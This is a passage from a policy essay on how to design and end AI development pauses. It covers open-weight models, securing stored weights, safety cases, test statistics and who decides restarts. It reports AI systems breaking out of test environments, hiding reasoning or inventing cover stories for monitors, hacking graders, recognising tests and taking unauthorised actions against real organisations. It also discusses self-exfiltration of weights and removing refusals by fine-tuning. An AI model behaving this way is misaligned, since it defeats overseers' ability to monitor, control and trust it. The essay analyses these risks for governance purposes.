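None of the six options works once a developer has published a model's weights. The developer can remove the files from its own site, which will stop some casual users, but it can't delete the copies on other people's machines. Its classifiers run on its own servers, so a downloaded model can run without them. Anyone with the weights can also train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

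MIRI's draft would ban training any more models above 10²⁴ FLOP, but it couldn't get rid of those whose weights are already public. These include DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could still run both on the 16 H100s that the draft would let anyone own without inspection. Those have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and DeepSeek-R1's roughly 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each.

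A pause can still stop developers from publishing the weights of more models, and a ban on this may be the only urgent rule about existing models. Publishing weights can't be undone, whereas withdrawing a model by mistake would lose some revenue and inconvenience customers for a few weeks. The ban should start as soon as negotiations become public, because a developer that expects a pause could otherwise publish its best model the week before.

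The White House's recent AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review, according to the trade news site Forkast, which thinks this favours companies willing to publish their models' weights. If so, developers who release weights face the least review, even though they can't correct a mistake after release.

### Models in storage

A developer controls its private weights only as long as nobody steals them. In a pause, the stored models would be the most valuable targets because they are stronger than anything on sale. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these are difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.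 An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

A thief who copies the weights gets the result of a training run without doing any training, so inspectors who count computation would find nothing. The stolen model would also stay valuable for longer during a pause, since no signatory could train a better one. Nolan reports that Anthropic has tightened its internal security to make its models harder to steal. Withdrawing a model can also reduce the risk of theft, if the developer clears the weights from the machines that served it. Fable 5 was available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as Anthropic's own, and every system that holds the weights is another place to steal them from.

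A running model might also copy its own weights to an outside machine. Two of OpenAI's models have broken out of a test environment, and Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them. If such a model copied its weights out, the developer would have as little control over it as over a published one. Locking prevents this, because a model can't do anything while nobody is running it. If the rule allows safety testing, the danger remains, so the tests need strong isolation.

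Some people at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Mills. Companies could sell products in fields such as science and mathematics without giving customers the model itself. Keeping models internal would reduce misuse, but companies could still use them for their own research unless a waiting period or a cap prevented it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

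Signatories would need to give an auditor a confidential list of their stored models on the first day, because unknown models can't be restricted. Each entry could include a hash, as in annawang's filing rule. A sensible default would let developers keep selling models that are already public, with the weights frozen, and lock away stronger unreleased models except for approved safety tests. The developer with the best stored model would lose the most and so have the most reason to leave that model off the list. Hashes can't show that a model is missing, so the auditor would also have to search storage systems and training records and interview staff who worked on recent runs.

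## Choosing the evidence that ends a pause

Drafters of a pause that locks away models or holds back training runs also have to decide what will release them. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls stopping progress "red-lighting" and approving further steps once they are safe enough "green-lighting". A regime that does both is harder to design than one that only stops progress. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, thinks an international body would struggle to approve new models unless countries shared their algorithms. Signatories could agree to stop first and work out approval later, but if someone keeps improving models despite the pause, the signatories may soon need a way to approve their own next step.

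Published proposals and this year's pauses have used four kinds of resumption condition.

| Condition | What it demands | How developers can meet it too easily | How it can become impossible to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | Waiting | By doing nothing | Only if signatories keep postponing it |
| Passed tests or working safeguards | Results above a pass mark, or named controls in place | By picking weak tests, or retrying until one goes well | The pass mark is zero failures, or no strong model can pass |
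| An accepted safety case | An argument that convinces a reviewer | By finding a sympathetic reviewer | The reviewer can always think of one more thing that might go wrong |
| Broad agreement | Convincing most scientists, and perhaps the public | By choosing whose opinion counts | A few people hold out, or want proof that only a finished system could give |

### Waiting for a date, or for rivals

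A fixed end date works for a pause whose purpose takes a known amount of time. If signatories stop training so that engineers can install monitoring in every data centre, and the work takes four months, a four-month pause makes sense. A fixed date works badly for a pause for alignment research, because nobody knows how long that research will take.

The terms of a pause can also combine a date with evidence, and their wording then decides who has to prove what. If training may restart "not before 1 July, and then only with a reviewer's approval", unclear evidence keeps the pause going. If it restarts "on 1 July unless a reviewer objects", unclear evidence ends the pause. Evidence about AI risk is usually unclear, so the "unless" wording would often work like a plain date. Anthropic will postpone its January restart if it isn't satisfied with its own safety progress, which is closer to the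 "unless" wording.

A company that pauses alone can make its restart depend on what its rivals do. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a plan in which one company stops training first, moves its staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if the others don't follow. This limits the company's losses if nobody else pauses, but it also lets rivals end the pause easily by continuing to train.

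Someone would still have to decide whether rivals had followed a company's pause. If a rival halts pretraining but continues post-training, executives could disagree about whether that is a pause or a trick. Irving argues that a company promising to pause only if others do is committing to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors, which companies tend not to do. A restart rule tied to rivals' behavior would be easier to apply if it listed what a rival has to stop and by when.

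### Safeguards that engineers can install

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, paused some of its own work and named the safeguards that would end the pause. AISI tests frontier models, sometimes with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, to learn what an attacker could do with them. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had run one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

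The AI Security Institute stopped its highest-risk cyber tests and committed to three changes before restarting them. It would tighten its controls on internet access, monitor tests in real time, and reassess how it designs the tests and their environments. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October, about nine weeks after the incident, it had made the changes and could resume most of its evaluations.

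The list was short, and everything on it was within the institute's power, which probably helps explain why the pause ended so soon. But a company could complete a list like this without having safeguards that work. It could install real-time monitoring and miss most of the alarms, and almost any review would count as reassessing a test's design. The drafter of a joint pause could ask for a result instead, such as monitors catching 95 of 100 staged escape attempts that their operators didn't know about in advance.

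Repeating the test that went wrong would also help. The agents misbehaved in about 8% of the institute's runs. If nothing had changed, the chance of 122 clean runs in a row would be about 1 in 30,000, so a clean repeat would be very strong evidence that the new controls had an effect. It would be much weaker evidence that the problem was gone, because 122 clean runs are still compatible with a misbehaviour rate of about 2.4%.

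Evaluations of dangerous capabilities are an awkward condition for ending a pause, because models don't lose abilities during one. If a model can help someone make a pathogen and the terms keep it locked until it no longer can, the developer has to remove the knowledge or keep the model locked forever. Any stronger successor would probably have the same problem. Alaga and Schuett avoid this by letting work restart at safety thresholds that a developer can meet by improving its safeguards. But those thresholds can also be set too high to meet, as a demand for safeguards that can never be bypassed would be today.

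### What a clean test can prove

A model may not be very safe even if testers try 30,000 times to make it do something forbidden, such as helping with a cyberattack, and fail every time.

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper limit on p with 95% confidence, testers solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. When n is large, this limit is very close to 3/n, so 30,000 trials without a failure give a limit of about 1 in 10,000. The true rate may be far lower, perhaps even zero, but the test can't rule out rates below that limit. If people use the model a million times a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means about 100 failures a day.

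| Trials with no failures | Failure rate the test can't rule out (95% confidence) | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

Whether 100 failures a day is tolerable depends on what a failure is. That rate might be fine if a failure means the model is rude. If each failure gives a stranger a working attack on a hospital's computers, one a day is too many, and the developer would need millions of trials without a failure to show that the rate is lower than that.

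Running millions of trials is feasible when each one is a single question, but much harder when each is an agent working for an hour. With 1,000 agents running at once, 30,000 one-hour trials take 30 hours, and 3 million take 125 days. Evaluators would also need a reliable way to spot failures in 3 million hours of work, which is too much for people to read.

Developers can also pass by trying repeatedly. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. If a developer makes 20 slightly different versions with that same rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The developer could then submit that version and honestly report that it passed. The terms should therefore require developers to register each test in advance and report every result, including failures. The terms should also say what happens after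 a single failure. If testers allow one, they need about 47,000 trials to support the same 1 in 10,000 claim.

The arithmetic also assumes that the trials resemble real use, an assumption that attackers deliberately break. An attacker who finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards can reuse and share it, and Scher and colleagues point out that such prompts are still relatively easy to find for frontier models. Random trials estimate how often ordinary users will run into trouble, but to estimate what a determined attacker can do, testers have to employ skilled people to attack the model and measure how long they take to succeed.

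### Models that recognise a test

A clean test result is weak evidence if the model behaves well only because it detects the test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. In September, Amodei described how the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hack the "grader", the program that scored their work. A company that relied on the score alone might have recorded a success.

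Even a fairly small difference between testing and real use can invalidate the calculation. Suppose a model correctly identifies 99% of its trials as tests and behaves well in those. Only 300 of the 30,000 trials show what it does when it thinks nobody is checking. The failure rate that the test can't rule out rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, which at a million uses a day means 10,000 possible failures instead of 100. If the model identifies every test, the trials provide no information about its behaviour outside tests, however many there are.

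A drafter can respond by asking for evidence other than test results. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models. An evaluator with access to the training records may find that the company rewarded a model for cheating, even if the model never cheats when tested.

Another option is to end the pause in stages. A developer might at first allow 1,000 uses of a model a day and have people check all of them. If the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, the checkers would expect to see a failure about every ten days. This would be slow, but the evidence would come from real use. It wouldn't work for a failure that is disastrous the first time it happens.

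The AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A test that comes after training can't make the training run safe, so a condition for restarting training has to cover the closed environments the model will train in, the monitoring during the run, and who can stop it.

### Building a safety case

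A safety case can bring these kinds of evidence together. The UK nuclear industry formally adopted the technique in 1965, and people have since used it for software in cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on applying it to frontier AI. Because a safety case is an argument, the developer has to present test results and explain why they justify the conclusion, and someone else can disagree.

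Suppose a developer has paused internal use of a new model because the model might copy its weights to an outside machine. The developer now wants its engineers to use the model for writing code.

1. **Draw the boundary.** The developer lists everything it answers for, such as the model, the machines it runs on, the monitors, and the staff who can change the settings. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains why this comes first. If the boundary is too small, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too large, the developer has to answer for things it can't control.
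2. **Fix the conditions.** Two hundred engineers will use the model for 90 days, only for code, on a network whose single outside connection carries at most one gigabyte a day.
3. **State the claim.** Under these conditions, the chance that the model copies its weights out of the company is below 1 in 10,000.
4. **Make the argument.** The developer gives two reasons. The model isn't skilled enough to get past the network controls. Even if it were, its weights take up 700 gigabytes, and only 90 gigabytes could leave in 90 days.
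5. **Supply the evidence.** Testers gave the model every help they could on a replica of the network, and it failed to copy anything out in 300 attempts. Engineers measured the connection, and hired hackers couldn't raise its limit.
6. **Face the challenge.** An independent reviewer looks for gaps and decides whether to accept the case.

A good reviewer would find several gaps. The 300 failed attempts rule out only a success rate above 1 in 100, so a claim of 1 in 10,000 has to depend mostly on the slow connection. The claim covers only the weights, but 90 gigabytes could hold about 15 billion words of the model's output, which might be enough to train a smaller copy of it. The reviewer might also ask who can raise the limit, because a model that helps engineers with their code might be able to trick one of them into doing it.

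The developer could respond by cutting the limit to ten megabytes a day, requiring two people to approve any increase, and widening the claim to cover the model's outputs. The reviewer might then accept the case for 30 days instead of 90, or reject it. Either way, they would be arguing about something specific, which is better than asking the developer whether it is satisfied with its progress.

Long doubts that these methods work for advanced AI, because anyone who tries them immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems. The example suggests some of the difficulties. Its boundary was easy to draw around one network, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ended up on another company's servers. Its conditions were narrow, whereas millions of people use a general chatbot for almost anything. Safety engineers usually study harm from a system's intended use, while frontier developers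 also have to worry about people misusing the model and about the model itself working against them.

Reviewers would also need to know how much risk is acceptable. In the example, the developer simply chose 1 in 10,000. Without an agreed number, reviewers could accept nearly any case or reject them all, depending on how strict they are. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the regulation of AI. The first is the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks, and another is independent verification of safety claims.

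### Why "the model cannot do it" expires

The developer's first reason in the example, that the model lacks the skill, is called an inability argument. The AISI has published a template for such arguments, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites it along with a 2024 version for cyberattacks. An inability argument is attractive because it is simple. If a model can't write a working attack, it doesn't matter whether it would try, who is using it or how good the monitors are.

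An inability argument stops being true as models improve. One about hacking would have been sound for the weak models of 2023, but by July 2026, agents from several companies were attacking real systems during tests. In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, a claim that models can't do this might hold for less than a year.

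An inability argument can also fail while training is paused, because users keep finding better prompts and developers keep building better tools. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes the safety case as a process that continues throughout a system's life. At the least, a drafter should give each accepted case an expiry date and require a new case whenever the model gets a new tool or starts working with a larger group of agents.

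Ending a pause on training means permitting a model that doesn't exist yet. Even if a developer proves that its current model can't make a bioweapon, the next one might be able to. To restart training, the developer needs to argue that the run itself will be safe. It might argue that it will test saved copies often enough to notice a dangerous skill early, that it will stop training if it finds one, and that nobody can steal the copies in the meantime.

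So developers eventually have to argue that their safeguards would hold even against a capable model, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the model being weak. But safeguards also weaken as models improve. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is useful only while that reasoning is honest, and insiders told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes produce a cover story for their monitors. A developer's best argument that a strong model is safe may depend on another strong model, which the developer must then also show to be safe.

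### Scientific consensus and public support

Some people want a far higher standard than one reviewer's acceptance. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would stay until scientists broadly agree that developers can build such AI "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports doing so (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Tens of thousands of people signed the statement in 2025, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to the institute, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed.

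The statement's signatories disagree about what it asks for. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban" and contrasted it with the temporary pause that the institute sought in 2023. Both readings are reasonable, because the statement amounts to a permanent ban only if nobody can ever meet its conditions. If scientists could agree on a safe method in ten years, it would be a safety requirement.

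Public support is also hard to measure, though it looks easier than the other condition. The institute released a national poll with the statement, in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Another 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, apparently counting everyone who didn't choose unregulated development as an opponent of racing. A drafter would need to settle in advance how the question is worded and which countries get a say. A company with a large advertising budget could still try to sway public opinion during the pause.

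Scientific consensus has similar problems. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The ban could end, for example, when fewer than 5% of researchers give that answer. But whoever wrote the rule would have to decide who counts as a researcher. If they included everyone who works for a frontier company, hiring could change the result. If they included only people who study catastrophic risk, many of whom entered the field because they were worried, the share might never fall below 5%.

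Scher and colleagues, who also want to prevent superintelligence, describe in more detail what might lift their restrictions. They suggest a strong field of alignment research that has solved problems for years, an established consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models, and a single cautious development project under global monitoring. World leaders might add other conditions, such as dealing with mass unemployment or the concentration of power. The research track record is the best of these ideas because people can check whether researchers' predictions came true. But the agreement forbids stronger models, so researchers would be building that record on relatively weak ones, and Scher and colleagues expect tougher alignment problems to appear only at higher levels of capability. Someone could therefore always argue that the record doesn't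 apply to stronger models.

They accept that their halt could last decades. They write that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that it is hard to be confident about any solution. They also admit that the agreement might collapse first. Leaders who suspected a secret project elsewhere would have to weigh the danger of waiting against the danger of building superintelligence themselves.

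In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) does not think a pause that nobody can end is a serious risk. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people won't forget about it, and a later generation can decide to restart development. On this view, current leaders have little reason to accept a large danger now just to ensure that their successors resume. The argument is fairly convincing about the very long run but less useful for the next ten years, when a strict condition for ending the pause might drive countries out of the agreement before they could meet it.

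### The dispute over safety-case-based pacing

In November 2026 the debate turned to whether safety cases should control the pace of AI at all. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, describes a popular plan in which a company must argue convincingly that a model won't cause harm or escape human control before deploying it. If outside auditors aren't convinced, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns.

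Westover's first objection is that this plan takes effect too late. A driver heading for a cliff should brake well before the edge, even with a perfect map, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. Westover asks readers to imagine a magic box that always correctly predicts whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. Even with the box, a company could get close to building a dangerous model, have its methods stolen, and see someone else build and deploy it. The box would have given no warning, because the company itself did nothing harmful.

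Stopping late also makes it harder to persuade others to stop. Rivals have little reason to believe a company that promises to halt when things get dangerous, and more reason to believe one that is already giving something up. A halt that depends on a future finding could also come too suddenly for countries to negotiate an international agreement. If a bad result can stop a company's work, the company has less reason to run difficult cyber tests or to release models where outsiders can find their faults.

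The other main objection is that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while companies pressed them to let work continue. Westover expects the result to be companies "continuing dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Rules this vague would also let officials favour one company over another. And because a bad test can fail safe models as well as pass unsafe ones, the rules could make a pause too long and let an adversary build powerful AI first.

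Westover would limit AI research immediately and argue about evidence later. Companies might have to do their AI research without models less than six months old, or without any made after January 2026. They might also have to cut the computing power they use for it to 10% of its level at the end of 2026, or to zero. Meanwhile, they would improve their security, and researchers would develop a proper science of risk assessment. Westover concedes that weak security isn't obviously a reason to stop now, because better models might help companies secure their systems, and a later pause might achieve more.

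Amodei prefers to block models whose safety and security haven't kept up with their capabilities. In Amodei's view, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong, and the right choices can make the risks very small. If so, a limit on speed alone would slow a careful company as much as a careless one and give neither a reason to improve its safeguards. It would also delay the benefits of AI and could help authoritarian states catch up.

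Amodei's proposal also avoids some of Westover's objections. Its risk assessments would cover security and begin when training starts, and its waiting period would apply whether or not anyone had found a fault in the new model. Westover's argument is strongest against a law that requires only safety cases.

Someone still has to judge the evidence. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process so that officials don't make arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland replies that contested decisions are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, but would still give the government the power to block models, arguing that it would be worse to trust companies to weigh their own risks and benefits.

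Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei's position assumes that good engineering and moderate caution can make AI risks acceptable. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence. This is probably the main disagreement. Auditors can check whether a company has been careful, but if the remaining problems are unsolved scientific ones rather than mostly a matter of care, a company could do everything on the auditors' list and still build something it can't control.

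A drafter unsure which view is right could limit research computing or the age of research models from the first day, then loosen the limit in small steps as safety cases are accepted. If the evidence were unclear, the limit would stay in place. Amodei might object that this punishes companies for the immaturity of the science, and Westover might worry that auditors would loosen the limit too readily. The first steps should therefore be reversible by the signatories, such as allowing one monitored training run, and should not include releasing a model's weights.

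## Deciding who declares a pause over

If a limit loosens each time a reviewer accepts a safety case, the choice of reviewer may matter as much as the evidence. A good reviewer would have access to the developer's systems and records, understand them, have no stake in a restart, and decide quickly, but no candidate meets all four criteria.

| Who decides | Access | Expertise | Independence | Speed |
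|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paused developer | Complete | Highest | None | Days |
| The other developers | Poor, unless rivals share secrets | High | Poor, since each has a stake in the race | Weeks, if they agree |
| A private auditor | Whatever its contract allows | Good, if it can afford the staff | Depends on who hires and pays it | Weeks |
| A national agency | Whatever the law compels | Often thin | Free of company money, exposed to politics | Weeks in an emergency, otherwise probably months |
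| An international body | Whatever its members allow | Potentially good | Free of any one company, but not of its members | Slow when members disagree |

A company that pauses alone can reasonably decide for itself when to restart, as Anthropic will in January, because no rival gave anything up in return. If each company in a joint pause did the same, every signatory would be relying on the others' assessments of themselves. Better information wouldn't solve this, because executives can dismiss the warnings they receive. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

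Rival developers would understand a safety case better than most officials, but their votes would depend on where they stood in the race. A company three months behind would gain by keeping the leader stopped. A company that wants to restart its own work might approve a rival's weak case and expect the same in return. If competitors decided together when one of them could produce again, they would also come close to the agreements to limit output that Felstead says American courts condemn outright.

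A national agency can compel access. In June, the US Commerce Department stopped and restarted two frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within three weeks, though its letter gave no details of the danger. A bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

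### When nobody decides in time

The terms also have to settle what happens if the decision is late or never made. Under an objection rule, work resumes on a set date unless the reviewer objects, while under an approval rule it stays stopped until the reviewer approves.

Suppose a joint pause covers the internal use of new models, and a panel of five decides by majority when each developer may resume. A developer files its safety case on 1 March, and the panel has until 30 April to review it. Under the objection rule, the developer's engineers may use the model from 1 May unless three members object. Under the approval rule, the engineers may use it once three members approve.

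If the panel finishes on time and all five members agree, the two rules give the same result. But if the tests run three weeks late and the panel hasn't voted by 30 April, the objection rule lets the engineers start using the model on 1 May, before anyone has finished checking it. Under the approval rule, they are still waiting on 20 May, even though nobody has found a fault.

Now suppose the tests finish on time, but two members approve, two object, and one abstains because the evidence is too thin. The model restarts under the objection rule, because two objections are too few to prevent it, but stays locked under the approval rule, because two approvals are too few to permit a restart. An abstention is in effect a vote for the default, and members who fear blame will be tempted to abstain.

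The default also changes how people behave before the deadline. Under an objection rule, a developer gains from anything that slows the panel, such as sending 10,000 pages of logs in the last week. Under an approval rule, the panel has little reason to hurry, because people will blame it for approving a model that escapes, but few will notice if a safe model stays locked for an extra month.

American drug law uses both rules. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after filing its plans unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves. A pause could also use both. Steps that are hard to undo, such as publishing a model's weights or training a much stronger model, should need approval. The objection rule would be enough for a small change that the developer can reverse within an hour, such as a new filter.

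### Deadlines, appeals and partial restarts

A deadline is only fair if the clock starts when the developer has supplied everything the panel needs, and stops whenever the developer owes an answer. The terms would need to list the required documents, or the panel could keep calling the file incomplete. If the panel misses its deadline, the case could pass to a substitute reviewer for another 30 days. But the substitute could be late too, so the terms would still need a default outcome for when neither reviewer decides in time.

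A developer should be able to appeal a refusal. It is less obvious who should be able to appeal an approval. A rival might have spotted a real danger, or it might just want to keep its competitor paused. An appeal from an employee or evaluator who has seen the evidence would be more credible, and a rival could pass its concerns to one of them.

The terms should also keep work stopped while an appeal is pending. Waiting delays the developer by a few weeks if the panel was right to approve, but if the panel was wrong and the developer has already restarted, a dangerous model may be in use by the time the appeal succeeds. To keep the delay short, the appeal body could check whether the panel followed its own criteria and explained its reasons, and send any new evidence back to the panel. Repeating the tests would take far longer.

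A divided panel may still agree to a partial restart. The Commerce Department used one in June, when it cleared Mythos 5 for some US organisations first. Similarly, a panel that won't let 200 engineers use a model for 90 days might let 20 use it for a month with every session logged. The developer will probably then argue that the panel should allow more because nothing went wrong. But a month of light use is weak evidence of safety, so each permission should expire unless the panel renews it under the same approval rule.

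A joint pause also needs a rule on whether developers restart separately or together. If each restarts when its own case succeeds, the best-prepared company gets a head start. This rewards safety work, but rivals that are still stopped may decide the pause has effectively ended and leave. If everyone has to wait for the last company, nobody gains a lead, but one careless developer can hold up all the others. A compromise would be to approve companies separately but let them restart only on fixed dates, perhaps once a quarter, so that a company that missed one date would know when the next one was.

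### Who has these powers now

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes its four layers of controls:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they don't hack other systems.
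2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The auditor is the only outsider in this chain, and it reports to the company's directors. Under these terms it cannot order a stop or approve a restart. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump said AI firms should police themselves, though the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to put these steps into law. Amodei called the accord only "a start".

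It had no dates until December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December 2026 each company will form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee.

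The pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline, so a pause that ended "when the auditor reports" could last indefinitely. The accord also has little effect on an actual restart. Anthropic may resume pretraining in January, possibly before its minimum standards are due, and it doesn't need its new auditor's consent.

Trump also said in September that he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He didn't name possible members. Such a board could become the missing decision-maker, but only if it had the legal power to stop work.

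Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the category that includes the models behind chatbots. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

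The European Commission can order a stop only to a model's availability on the European market. The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, so on a plain reading the Commission can't halt a training run. It also has no general power to license a restart. The closest equivalent is a settlement, in which a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk and the Commission makes the promise binding and declares that it has no further grounds for action. A settlement would work quite well for ending a single company's suspension, because the company would know exactly what it had promised, but it couldn't end a joint pause on training.

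Amodei's proposed law would go further. In June, he called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for mandatory testing of models above a compute threshold in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A qualified third party would do the testing, and the government could then block or reverse a release. In November, in a passage that Lifland quotes, he proposed extending this power to "internal frontier training/deployments" and asked for a well-defined administrative process.

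Separating the tests from the decision is probably this plan's most useful feature for a pause. Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information they need, and the government could rely on specialists without employing them all. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

The plan is weaker on what happens when officials make no decision. Amodei modelled it on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it. That is an approval rule, whereas a power to block works more like an objection rule, because nothing stops the company if officials never reach a decision. Amodei's waiting period also ends by itself unless an agency lengthens it. If a law based on this outline is meant to end a pause as well as start one, it should state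 that a blocked developer needs written approval to resume, and what the developer has to show to get it.

| Body | Can it order a stop? | Can it approve a restart? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors under the White House Accord | No | No |
| European Commission | Yes, for models on the EU market | Not as such, but it can accept binding commitments and close a case |
| Government under Amodei's outline | Yes, for release, training and internal use | Only by lifting its own block |
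| US Commerce Department, June 2026 | Yes, through export controls | Yes, by lifting them in stages |

### Auditors without penalties, and the charge of capture

In a September essay, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Five days later, Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that the monitoring works because it is backed by heavy fines.

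Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that if the evaluators earn as much, the money will come from funders with large stakes in Anthropic, and if they earn about $80,000, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to expose. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and isn't meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

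Karpf's criticism applies strongly to the accord, which the companies signed twelve days later and which has no penalties. It is less fair to Amodei. Karpf writes that Amodei wants people to trust the industry to regulate itself, but in June Amodei had asked for binding rules and government power to block releases. The September essay also called on governments to require other frontier companies to accept embedded evaluators.

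Pay would remain a problem under a law, since governments rarely match technology salaries. Bank supervisors also earn less than many of the people they supervise, and Karpf's own argument suggests that legal authority can make up for some of the difference. The law could also have an agency choose the auditors and pay them from a levy on the companies, and it could bar auditors from joining a company for, say, two years after reviewing it. None of this would help much if auditors still needed the company's permission to see the evidence.

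The charge of regulatory capture goes further because it concerns who writes the rules. Karpf says Amodei calls only for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring every company to do the testing Anthropic already does. Amodei said in September that Anthropic's support for regulation had led people to accuse it of capture.

In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from liability for harm. Mowshowitz, a critic of Anthropic's safety standards, quotes and strongly agrees with both positions. A company seeking legal protection would normally ask for the opposite. The compute threshold in the June plan would also spare small developers the cost of testing, which addresses the common complaint that safety rules protect big companies from new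 rivals.

These replies don't deal with capture at the moment of restart. A company that helped write the criteria will probably have its paperwork ready first, so it may be the first to resume even if it acts in good faith. Publishing the criteria before the pause begins would reduce this advantage, and so would restarting everyone on the same fixed dates.

The government could also favour a company for political reasons. Amodei's June plan would limit the blocking power to the four named risks and add protections against favouritism. An appeal body that reads officials' written reasons would be one such protection, because it would make it harder to refuse one company and approve another on the same evidence.

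### Who could loosen an international agreement

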